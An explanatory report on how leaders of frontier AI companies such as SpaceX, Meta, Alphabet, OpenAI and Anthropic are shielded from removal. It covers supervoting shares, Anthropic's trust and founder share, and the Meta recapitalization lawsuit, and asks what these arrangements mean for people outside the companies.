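# How leaders of frontier AI companies are protected from removal, and what that means for people outside the company

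## How a company's leaders are normally removed, and who has no say in it

The few companies that develop the most capable AI systems include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceX, the rocket company that also makes the Grok models. At most of these companies, investors cannot replace the leaders without the consent of a founder, a trust or a nonprofit. The general term for this is insulation from removal, which covers any legal or practical arrangement that stops shareholders, directors or others from replacing a company's leaders.

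Lawyers and investors have long argued about such arrangements, mostly as a matter between managers and the people whose money they manage. AI also affects people outside that relationship. In the post introducing the trust with power over its board, Anthropic listed national security risks, large-scale economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity" among the technology's possible harms, alongside enormous benefits to health and safety. Most of the people who would suffer those harms own no shares in an AI company and have never had any part in choosing its leaders.

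### The ordinary chain of control

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so its corporation law is the usual reference point. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting. Each share carries one vote unless the company's founding charter (its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. The candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, unless the company has adopted a stricter rule. An unopposed candidate can win with a single vote, so shareholders who want to vote a director out usually need a rival candidate to vote for.

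The board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* leaves the choice of officers to the company's bylaws or its board. In practice the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her, normally by a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. Chief executives are usually directors too, and only shareholders can remove a director, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. The Delaware Court of Chancery restated that rule in 2010, in *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, when it struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk a company's board. A chief executive dismissed by the board may therefore remain a director until the shareholders act.

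Holders of a majority of a company's shares can ordinarily vote out one director or the whole board without giving a reason. A shareholder can also submit a resolution, called a shareholder proposal, for all the shareholders to vote on. These proposals typically ask the board to adopt a policy or publish a report. Most are advisory, so the board may decline to act even on one that passes.

Shareholders can sue directors who breach their fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders.

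Shareholders can also sell their shares. Heavy selling lowers the share price, which hurts directors who are paid in shares and makes the company cheaper to buy. A bidder who acquires most of the votes can elect new directors, who can choose a new chief executive. Even when no one bids, the chance of a bid gives managers a reason to keep the share price up.

All these rights belong to shareholders. Anthropic concluded from this that the main ways corporate law holds directors accountable push them to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic had a reason to stress this point, because it was explaining why it wanted a different arrangement for itself, but its account of who can elect and remove directors matches the statute.

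### Where protection breaks the chain

The simplest way to protect a leader from removal is to give them control of board elections. A company's charter can allow supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares but the same claim on profits. SpaceX's class B shares have ten votes each, and the class A shares it sold to the public have one, according to *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters explainer published in The Star. A founder who holds enough supervoting shares decides every board election, however the other investors vote.

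A charter can also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Under the Delaware Code, only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A class may consist of a single share. This matters for AI companies because a body with hardly any money in the business can choose most of the board, and keep that power no matter how many ordinary shares other people buy.

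Under stock-exchange rules, a listed company is a "controlled company" if one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. It is then exempt from some requirements on board independence, such as having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic, which is preparing to list on Nasdaq, is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which cites the company's filing. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

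Staggered elections also protect directors from removal. On a staggered board, the directors sit in two or three groups and shareholders elect one group a year, so with three groups each director serves for three years. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove these directors early only for cause, and Deal Lawyers (2020) describes the courts' threshold for cause as too high for a would-be acquirer to rely on. On a nine-seat board with three equal groups, a bidder who wins every contest takes three seats at the first annual meeting and gains a majority only at the second. A Delaware company can leave up to 13 months between those meetings, and *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016) connects that wait with the directors' ability to "just say no" to a hostile bid. Most large US companies now elect every director annually,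 but by KSL's account, Anthropic's board is set to become staggered once most of its co-founders have left and their special voting stock has lapsed.

Most protective arrangements leave intact the board's formal power to remove the chief executive, but SpaceX's does not. Wang and Binnie (2026) reported in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that only the holders of class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director, and that Musk was to control that vote. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, told them that the provision is uncommon. A controlling shareholder normally lets the board decide whether to dismiss the chief executive and relies on the power to replace the board.

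A founder with most of the votes prevails in the end under either arrangement, but under the usual one, directors who have lost confidence in the founder can act first. They can dismiss the founder as chief executive and explain why in public, and the founder must then remove them to return. The SpaceX provision appears to prevent directors from doing this, though the governance experts whom Wang and Binnie consulted cautioned that its full effect depends on the company's founding documents. SpaceX is also a Texas company, so Delaware's rules do not determine the provision's effect.

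When shareholders' votes carry less weight, the threat of a takeover weakens too, because a bidder cannot gain control by buying the shares on offer. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or a tender offer (a public bid for the shares), or to remove directors by shareholder vote.

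Leaders who are protected from removal can still depend on investors. It is harder to stop investors from selling their shares than from removing leaders, and investors can also refuse to buy new shares. A developer that needs new money for chips and data centres has to keep some investors willing to provide it, even if none of them could ever remove its chief executive.

### Three groups without a vote

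Outside stakeholders are people affected by a company who neither own nor run it. They fall into three groups here, though one person can easily belong to all three.

The broadest group with no say is the public, which includes the people who use a company's products and others affected by them. One example is children on the social media platforms of Meta, which also develops AI. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. For years before that, Meta had pushed back against activist shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. The children had no standing at those meetings, and their interests came up only because some shareholders chose to raise them.

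Affected workers are people whose jobs, pay or conditions depend on AI but who are not employed by the developer. Examples include a call-centre agent whose employer hands the work to a chatbot built on the developer's model, and someone who rates the model's answers for a subcontractor.

External risk stakeholders are people outside the company who would be harmed by accidents, misuse or loss of control of its AI systems. They would include a hospital's patients if criminals used a model to write code that shut down the hospital's computers. In the most extreme case, the group includes everyone. KSL reported that Anthropic has warned its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people.

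Anthropic described the economic problem as one of externalities, the costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on a third party who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot charge for the harm it causes them. The argument is largely sound, but it counts workers among those who can bargain, which fits the developer's own employees much better than the groups just described. A call-centre agent has a contract with an employer that bought the model, and a person rating answers may have one with a subcontractor, so neither negotiates with the developer whose decisions change their working lives.

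By default, none of the three groups has a vote in the ordinary chain, though a company could change that. Directors need not own shares, and under the Delaware Code a charter may give voting rights to people who hold the company's debt. Few companies have had any reason to give a vote to people who bring them no money.

An outsider can buy a share in a listed company and get one vote among millions or billions. Shareholders can also see some of the company's records, but only for a purpose reasonably related to their interest "as a stockholder". A parent worried about a chatbot, or a translator worried about work, can therefore take part in removing leaders only as a very small investor, and has to present these concerns as an investor's.

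### Protected from investors, answerable to whom

When ordinary shareholders give up votes, those votes go to someone else, such as a founder, a group of founders, the trustees of a trust or the board of a nonprofit. People outside the company gain a say only if the new holder has both the power to replace the leaders and a reason to use it on outsiders' behalf. Outsiders can also lose influence. At an ordinary company, activist shareholders may win a majority for a proposal on child safety or layoffs and embarrass the board into acting. Where a founder casts most of the votes, such a proposal can pass only if the founder agrees with it.

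Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the affected people themselves, who cannot sue over the balance unless they also hold enough shares. When Anthropic explained why it also wanted a trust, it acknowledged that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

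Whether investors can remove a company's leaders is separate from whether those leaders answer to anyone else. A chief executive whom investors can easily dismiss may still answer to no one who cares about displaced workers. A founder with a majority of the votes is safe from investors and answers to nobody inside the company. Trustees with no financial stake come closer to standing in for outsiders who have no say, if they are willing to act against the leaders they oversee. Overseeing the trustees is also a difficulty. At Anthropic, the board chose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors.

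Protection from removal can free leaders to serve people outside the company, or it can leave them accountable to no one. Leaders who need not fear dismissal over a bad quarter can delay a profitable model, spend heavily on safety or turn down a lucrative customer. They can also ignore a warning, a lawsuit or a public outcry for longer than other leaders could.

The main developers differ in how their leaders can be removed. Microsoft and Amazon each have a single class of common stock with one vote per share, and no founder holds close to a majority, so their chief executives can be removed in the ordinary way. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the operating company, according to a lay guide by jeanne-s (2026). At Anthropic, a trust elects and removes most of the directors, while the seven co-founders will together cast 50.1% of the vote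 on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX use an older arrangement, in which the founders hold supervoting shares.

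## Supervoting shares at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The supervoting shares at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX carry ten votes each. The arithmetic of those votes determines how small a stake a founder can hold and still control the board, and explains how founders can lose control without anyone voting against them.

### How a minority of the shares becomes a majority of the votes

Suppose a company has N shares. A founder holds a fraction f of them, with k votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder then has kfN votes and the others have (1 − f)N. N cancels out, so the founder's fraction of the vote is:

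kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If a founder holds a fraction f of a company's shares, with k votes each, and every other share has one vote, the founder has a majority when kf > 1 − f, or f > 1/(k + 1). At ten votes a share, the threshold is one eleventh of the shares, or 9.1%. At twenty votes a share, which a few companies allow, it is 4.8%.

If a founder holds 13 of a company's 100 shares, and those 13 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 59.9%. If the company then raises money by selling 20 new ordinary shares, the total rises to 237 votes and the founder's 130 votes fall to 54.9% of it. If it sold 43 new shares instead, the founder would have exactly half the votes.

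Founders lose control faster when they sell their own stock. At Alphabet, as at many such companies, a supervoting share turns into an ordinary one when its owner sells it, so each share sold takes ten votes from the founder and gives one to other shareholders. In the example, a founder who sold four of the 13 shares would have 90 of 181 votes, or 49.7%, which is no longer a majority.

Nonvoting shares solve both problems for the founder. A company can sell them to raise money without changing anyone's share of the vote. It can also give every shareholder one nonvoting share for each share they already own. The founder in the example could then sell all 13 of their new shares and be left with 6.5% of the company but still 59.9% of the vote. Alphabet already has nonvoting stock, and Meta is trying to create some.

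### SpaceX

SpaceX became a large AI developer early in 2026, when it bought Elon Musk's company xAI (Fortune, 13 February 2026). xAI made the Grok models and owned the social network X. AI accounted for most of the group's capital spending in 2025, $12.7 billion of about $20.7 billion, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

Reported figures for Musk's share of the vote at SpaceX differ, but all those cited here are well above half. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, is dated 20 May 2026. According to investingLive's (2026) summary of the filing, Musk held 12.3% of the class A shares and 93.6% of the class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the vote. An article in Fortune (2026) reported that he had 79% of the vote and 42% of the equity. An amended prospectus, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, left his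 percentage of the vote after the sale blank. In July, after the sale, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) put it at nearly 85% in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*.

Musk's overall voting majority could shrink as SpaceX sells more class A shares, but two terms in the prospectus would remain in force even if he lost it. First, class B holders, voting separately, elect a majority of the board. The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to SpaceX that this right covers 51% of the directors and lasts as long as any class B share is outstanding (CII, 2026). Second, only class B holders can remove Musk.

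Class A holders take no part in either of these votes, so selling more class A shares cannot dilute Musk's say in them. Musk could also sell many of his own class B shares without losing his majority of that class. If the shares he sells convert to class A, as is usual, he keeps the majority as long as he holds more class B shares than all the other owners combined. Based on the holdings in the May filing, he could sell more than nine-tenths of his class B shares before losing it. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle quoted SpaceX's milder warning that he could keep control of most board seats if he retained "a significant portion" of these shares.

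Musk has had less protection at Tesla, his electric-car company, which has a single class of stock with one vote per share. In 2025 he argued that he needed more voting control there to feel comfortable building up its AI, because activist investors might otherwise take over. But according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, he also told investors that he did not want so much control that he "can't be thrown out if I go crazy". The share structure in SpaceX's prospectus gives him about as much control as he had said he did not want at Tesla.

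SpaceX also limits shareholder lawsuits. It has adopted a provision, allowed under Texas law, that bars suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Mint gave as a minimum, 3% is worth about $45 billion. By comparison, a Tesla shareholder with nine shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package and persuaded a court to cancel it, although Musk won it back on appeal. SpaceX also requires arbitration, which prevents investors from bringing a class action. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Mint that the company was "closing off every possible avenue" for shareholders to have influence.

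Investors can still sell their shares or decline to buy them. Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), a brief for investors, argues that they have the most leverage before a company lists, while it is still writing its terms. SpaceX went ahead with its share structure despite the objections. One research analyst told Reuters, in the explainer The Star published, that some investors might see the loss of voting power as "the price of access" to a company of SpaceX's scale.

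### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, has a holding close to the one in the worked example. He owns nearly all of Meta's class B stock, which has ten votes a share, and has about 61% of the vote, according to an investor filing published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors. The share counts in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) and *Form 10-Q* (2026) are consistent with that figure and imply that he owns about 13.5% of the equity.

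Sources disagree about how much of the vote at Alphabet its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold. Renta, who writes for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, puts it at 90% in *Who Will Control AI?* (2025). The ownership table in Alphabet's proxy statement (2026) gives Page 27.4% and Brin 25.3%, or 52.7% together. All directors and executive officers as a group have 54.3%. The higher figure is probably the founders' share of the class B stock, which is 89.4% in the same table, rather than their share of the total vote.

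Neither Larry Page nor Sergey Brin has a majority of Alphabet's votes alone, so if they disagreed, other investors could decide an election. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has less than 1% of the vote. The board can dismiss him, and the founders can together replace the board if they disagree with its decision. Supervoting shares therefore protect Pichai only while Page and Brin want him in the job. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive holds the controlling votes himself.

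Alphabet's third class of stock has no votes. It makes up 45% of the company's shares, and Alphabet uses it for all employee share awards, so paying staff in stock does not dilute the founders' votes.

Sonnenfeld and Tian, who study corporate leadership at Yale, cite Alphabet as a case where this protection worked. They write that Wall Street analysts pressed the company for years to spend less on projects such as DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and Waymo, its self-driving car business. The founders ignored the analysts, and Alphabet is now among the leaders in AI. Sonnenfeld and Tian concede that unequal voting is wrong for most companies and has been disastrous at some. Their example is good evidence that protected founders can disregard investors for a decade, but not that the founders used this freedom for anyone outside the company, since the benefit Sonnenfeld and Tian have in mind is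 a better return for shareholders.

Open MIC draws the opposite lesson from social media, where it says founders whom investors could not check made decisions that harmed the public. It calls the leaders of AI companies with supervoting shares "founder kings". But blaming the share structure for those harms assumes that ordinary investors would have prevented them, and the votes at Meta and Alphabet give some reason to doubt that.

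### The lawsuit over Meta's nonvoting shares

On 21 October 2026 Meta announced a recapitalization, a change to the kinds of shares a company has. It would give every shareholder one new nonvoting class C share for each class A or class B share they own. Zuckerberg could then sell up to half of his stake over time and keep all his votes. He could sell a fifth of his new shares immediately. Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reports an estimate from the lawsuits that this sale would bring him nearly $24 billion.

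Meta says it needs the flexibility to pay for AI. According to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*, the company's internal forecasts suggest it may have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, and it had planned to start by selling $60 billion of stock. Nonvoting shares would let Meta raise the money without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power.

But fundraising poses little immediate danger to Zuckerberg's majority. At Meta's spring value of about $1.7 trillion, selling $60 billion of ordinary one-vote shares would lower his share of the vote by only about one percentage point. Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion ordinary shares, nearly half as many shares as it has now, for him to lose his majority this way. He would lose it much sooner by selling his own stock, after selling about a third of his class B shares if they became ordinary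 shares when sold. The plan would therefore do more to let Zuckerberg sell shares than to let Meta raise money, at least at first.

Within a week, union pension funds and other shareholders filed a proposed class action against Zuckerberg and the directors (Rutz, 2026, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). Shareholders filed ten suits in all, and the lead plaintiffs include CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, and PFA, a Danish pension company. They say that Zuckerberg put undue pressure on the board and that the directors breached their fiduciary duties by agreeing to the plan.

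The case is in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes of this kind. In early November the court scheduled a January hearing on whether to block the plan before it took effect. Two weeks later Meta agreed not to issue the shares during the case, and the trial is now due to begin on 19 April 2027. The $60 billion share sale is also on hold, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*, because Meta does not expect to start it until class C shares are trading. Meta dropped a similar plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify in a Delaware lawsuit, but it has not dropped this one.

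The court had just ruled on a similar plan at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Its founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, also had ten-vote shares, but their voting share had fallen from 60% in 2021 to 50.3% by June 2026. At that rate they would have lost their majority by December. On 16 October Vice Chancellor Travis Laster issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the plan until the court decides the full case.

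Delaware amended its corporate law in 2025, making it easier for a company to avoid court review of whether a deal with its controlling shareholder is fair to the other shareholders. Except in a buyout of those shareholders, the company can now avoid review if either an informed, disinterested committee of directors or the disinterested shareholders approve the deal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026) describes the amendments as partly a response to a court ruling that had required both approvals. Renta describes them as a response to threats by Musk and Zuckerberg to move their companies to other states.

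Cloudflare's directors chose to use a committee, which had three members and its own lawyers and bankers, and met eighteen times over six months. But members had exchanged messages with the founders and allied directors on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set the messages to delete automatically. According to National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare*, the committee's bankers had noted a need to "figure out the narrative", and once Prince said he "loved" one structure, the committee pursued no other. Laster rejected the plaintiffs' other arguments under the new law but found a reasonable probability that the committee had not acted in good faith.

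The ruling may not settle much for Meta. In November the court allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate appeal on whether the old test of directors' good faith survives the 2025 amendments (Rutz, 2026, *Del. Judge Backs Cloudflare Appeal Over Founder Control*). Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) predicts that Meta's case will end differently, because Zuckerberg already has the votes under the company's charter, while Cloudflare's founders were about to lose theirs.

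Even if the plaintiffs win, Zuckerberg will keep his 61% of the vote until he chooses to sell. These suits challenge changes to the terms of a founder's control, so they are less of a threat to founders who set generous terms before their company went public, as Anthropic's co-founders did with their fixed 50.1% of the vote. The plaintiffs are also suing as shareholders, over fairness to shareholders. A win would leave pension funds better off but give people worried about Meta's AI no more say than before.

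### Votes on AI, child safety and human rights

Investors usually raise concerns through shareholder proposals. Meta's investors voted on ten in May 2026. The board opposed all of them and none passed, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). No proposal could have passed without Zuckerberg's support. He has about 3.4 billion votes, and shareholders cast just under 5 billion on each proposal, so one supported by every other voter would have received about 31% of the votes cast.

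The official results therefore show little about what other investors wanted. corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* estimates how they voted by subtracting Zuckerberg's votes from the votes against each proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis from a vendor of company-filings data, does the same with Alphabet's class B shares. Both sets of figures are estimates because neither company publishes its results by class of share, and both assume that the insiders voted all their shares with the board. The Alphabet percentages count abstentions, unlike the Meta ones.

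| Company | Subject of the proposal | Support as counted | Estimated support without the insiders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta | Data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta | Antisemitism and hate on its platforms | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta | Human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Meta | Child safety as a factor in executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |
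| Meta | Dual-class share structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Alphabet | Oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Board oversight of AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Alphabet | One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |

The founders' votes blocked changes to the share structure that other investors overwhelmingly wanted. The founders' votes did not decide the outcome on AI, child safety or human rights, because the other investors also voted against those proposals, usually by a wide margin. Only about one in nine votes outside Zuckerberg's holding supported the child-safety proposal, less than three months before Meta agreed to its large settlement over harm to children. Removing his extra votes would have given more power to investors who mostly agreed with him on that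 question.

Investors have sometimes come closer to a majority. In 2025, a proposal about hate on Meta's platforms won more than 46% of the votes cast by independent shareholders, its supporters calculated in a filing that ICCR (2026) published. The estimate for the similar proposal in 2026 is less than half that, though the two calculations may not be strictly comparable.

A proposal can also have an effect without passing. If a third of a company's investors want a report on AI data, directors who depend on those investors for re-election have a reason to negotiate. Zuckerberg's votes give Meta's directors much less reason to do so. John Elkann, one of those directors, received 82.7% of all votes but, by corpgov's estimate, only 44.6% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg. For the director who chairs the committee on pay and nominations, the figures were 86.4% and 56.3%. Zuckerberg's shares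 thus protect the whole board, including directors who have no supervoting stock.

In its proposal on AI data, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Meta for an annual report on the risks of improper data use to the company's business and to "public welfare". The board replied that it already had risk reviews, a privacy policy and a committee overseeing the subject, and that the report "would not provide additional benefit to our shareholders". It used the same words about the human rights and hate proposals. The board judged the proposals by their benefit to shareholders, although the harms they addressed would fall largely on people who own no Meta stock.

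Meta's board also opposed publishing vote results by class of share, which would have made these estimates unnecessary. About 65% of the votes outside Zuckerberg's holding supported publishing them.

Alphabet's board likewise opposed all ten proposals it faced in June 2026, mostly arguing that existing policies and reports were enough. One proposal, to write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter, may have had some effect before the vote. Alphabet had set up a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025, which it cited in opposing the proposal. The vendor's analysis treats the committee as a response to the proposal, but the timing alone cannot establish that, and the committee met only once in 2025.

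## Anthropic's trust and founder share

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each control board elections through one block of shares. Anthropic divides that power between the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes most of the directors, and the seven co-founders, who decide the general shareholder vote. That vote fills the other board seats and settles most other matters that go to shareholders. Neither the trust nor the co-founders need to own much of the company to keep their power. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with both arrangements in place.

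### How the trust works

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, as it closed its Series C funding round. Its investment documents had provided for a similar body, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, since 2021. That committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time in between to rework the design.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren, but these trustees pursue a stated goal that matches the company's own. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic strikes the balance expected of a public benefit corporation and pursues its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

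Anthropic's trust has no beneficiaries to enforce its terms, so someone else must hold the trustees to them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic itself can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. All three were outside counsel to Anthropic and helped draft the arrangement, so they know its terms well but are not neutral about its merits. They mention no such right for anyone outside the company. If the trustees neglected the public, apparently only Anthropic or those shareholders could sue, and they are also the parties most likely to clash with trustees who act for the public.

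The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in Anthropic. The board spent a year searching for the first five. Before sitting trustees elect a successor, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The chief executive can therefore influence but not veto the choice of people who could later turn his board against him. A trustee who wanted to confront the company would need fellow trustees' support to stay on after the one-year term.

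The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND. The other three ran charities: Kanika Bahl at Evidence Action, Zach Robinson at Effective Ventures US and Neil Buddy Shah at the Clinton Health Access Initiative. By July 2026 only Shah, who chairs the trust, remained. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar that month, and Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, lists only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke.

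Kingston thinks these trustees may cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control of AI systems less well. The newsletter thezvi similarly calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Workers affected by AI have arguably gained from the turnover, since Bernanke is an economist and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said his judgment would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workforces. People outside the company who are exposed to AI's risks have lost Christiano, the trustee whose work was most directly about keeping advanced AI under control.

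Trustees can also request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid effort and expense that clearly exceed the benefit. It must notify the trust before taking certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter as amended in September 2026, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect, but does not by itself let the trust forbid such a transfer.

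Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene on rare questions, such as whether its leaders have enough incentive to check a new model for catastrophic risks before trying to beat competitors to market. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

### From one director to a majority

The trust's class T stock at first let it elect one of five directors, rising to two and then three. Under an earlier charter, the trust would gain the right to elect a third director on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A commenter reproduced those terms in the online discussion *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

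By mid-2024 Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a single year, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The trust could therefore have gained the right to appoint a majority of the board by early 2025, depending on which funds counted and when the board made its determination. Anthropic first announced that trust-appointed directors were a majority on 14 April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Either the board made its determination late or the trust was slow to use its right.

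The trust's appointees held a majority on the board for less than six weeks. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned on 22 May, which by Kingston's count left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops. Anthropic's prospectus refers to a majority of the authorised seats, which is accurate even with one vacant because the trust has the right to fill four of the seven.

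Observers also disagree about which directors the trust elected. Anthropic credited the trust when Kreps and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined the board, but not when it announced the appointment of Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, in February 2026. The analysis by loops concludes by elimination that the trust elected Liddell. Kingston thinks Anthropic more likely counted Daniela Amodei among the trust's appointees in April. If so, the trust's majority of four included one of the executives the board supervises. The newsletter thezvi describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest.

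### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's listing gave the company five classes of common stock, three of which exist only to allocate votes. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), with some details from thezvi and Financial Express.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
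| A | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | Public investors, the co-founders and others |
| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon |
| T | Elects and removes a majority of directors; generally no other votes | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) |
| F | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | None | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) |
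| E | Votes on a limited set of matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |

Class N shares let Google and Amazon hold a large financial stake in Anthropic without voting in board elections. If a partner sells its class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become class A shares, which the buyer can vote.

According to thezvi, class E shares give employees votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so an employee who has pledged nothing would have little or no say. The class E shares end when the class F share does.

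### The founders' 50.1%

Unlike a block of ten-vote shares, the class F share has a fixed percentage of the vote, and its number of votes changes instead. If class A holders have V votes on the date that determines who can vote, the class F share has:

(0.501 / 0.499) × V, or about 1.004V

If class A shares carried 10 billion votes, the single class F share would carry about 10.04 billion, or 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion class A shares, the class F share's votes would rise to about 12.05 billion, keeping it at 50.1%. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Anthropic warned buyers of class A shares in its prospectus that they cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

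Each founder also has votes through 241 million to 245 million class A shares, counting certain stock options, according to Financial Express. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Because the seven holdings are nearly equal, the founders together would own about 14%. This would bring their combined share of the general vote to at least 57% if they all voted the same way, but the rules for the class F share let each founder vote his or her class A shares differently.

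The class F share lets the founders give away nearly all their stock and keep control. They hold 14% of the equity, so ordinary ten-vote shares would have given them about 62% of the vote. But they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. Supervoting shares usually become one-vote shares when they change hands, and if the donated shares had done so, the founders' share of the vote would have fallen to roughly 22%.

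Founder LLC began with seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each of them, including Dario Amodei, has one vote on how to use the class F share. A majority normally decides, so any four founders can direct 50.1% of the general vote, though some decisions need more than a majority. Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and the company acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.

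If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the class F share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the class A votes, provided there is a quorum. For example, if 60% of class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of class F votes do too, so the outcome depends on the class A holders. Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, so this rule would apply only if someone abstained or a departure left an even number.

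The class F share has no expiry date, according to Legal 500, but it can end if founders leave. If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, about 18 months after the number first fell below three. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the share. Until it lapses, power becomes more concentrated as founders leave. When only three remain, two of them can direct a majority of the vote.

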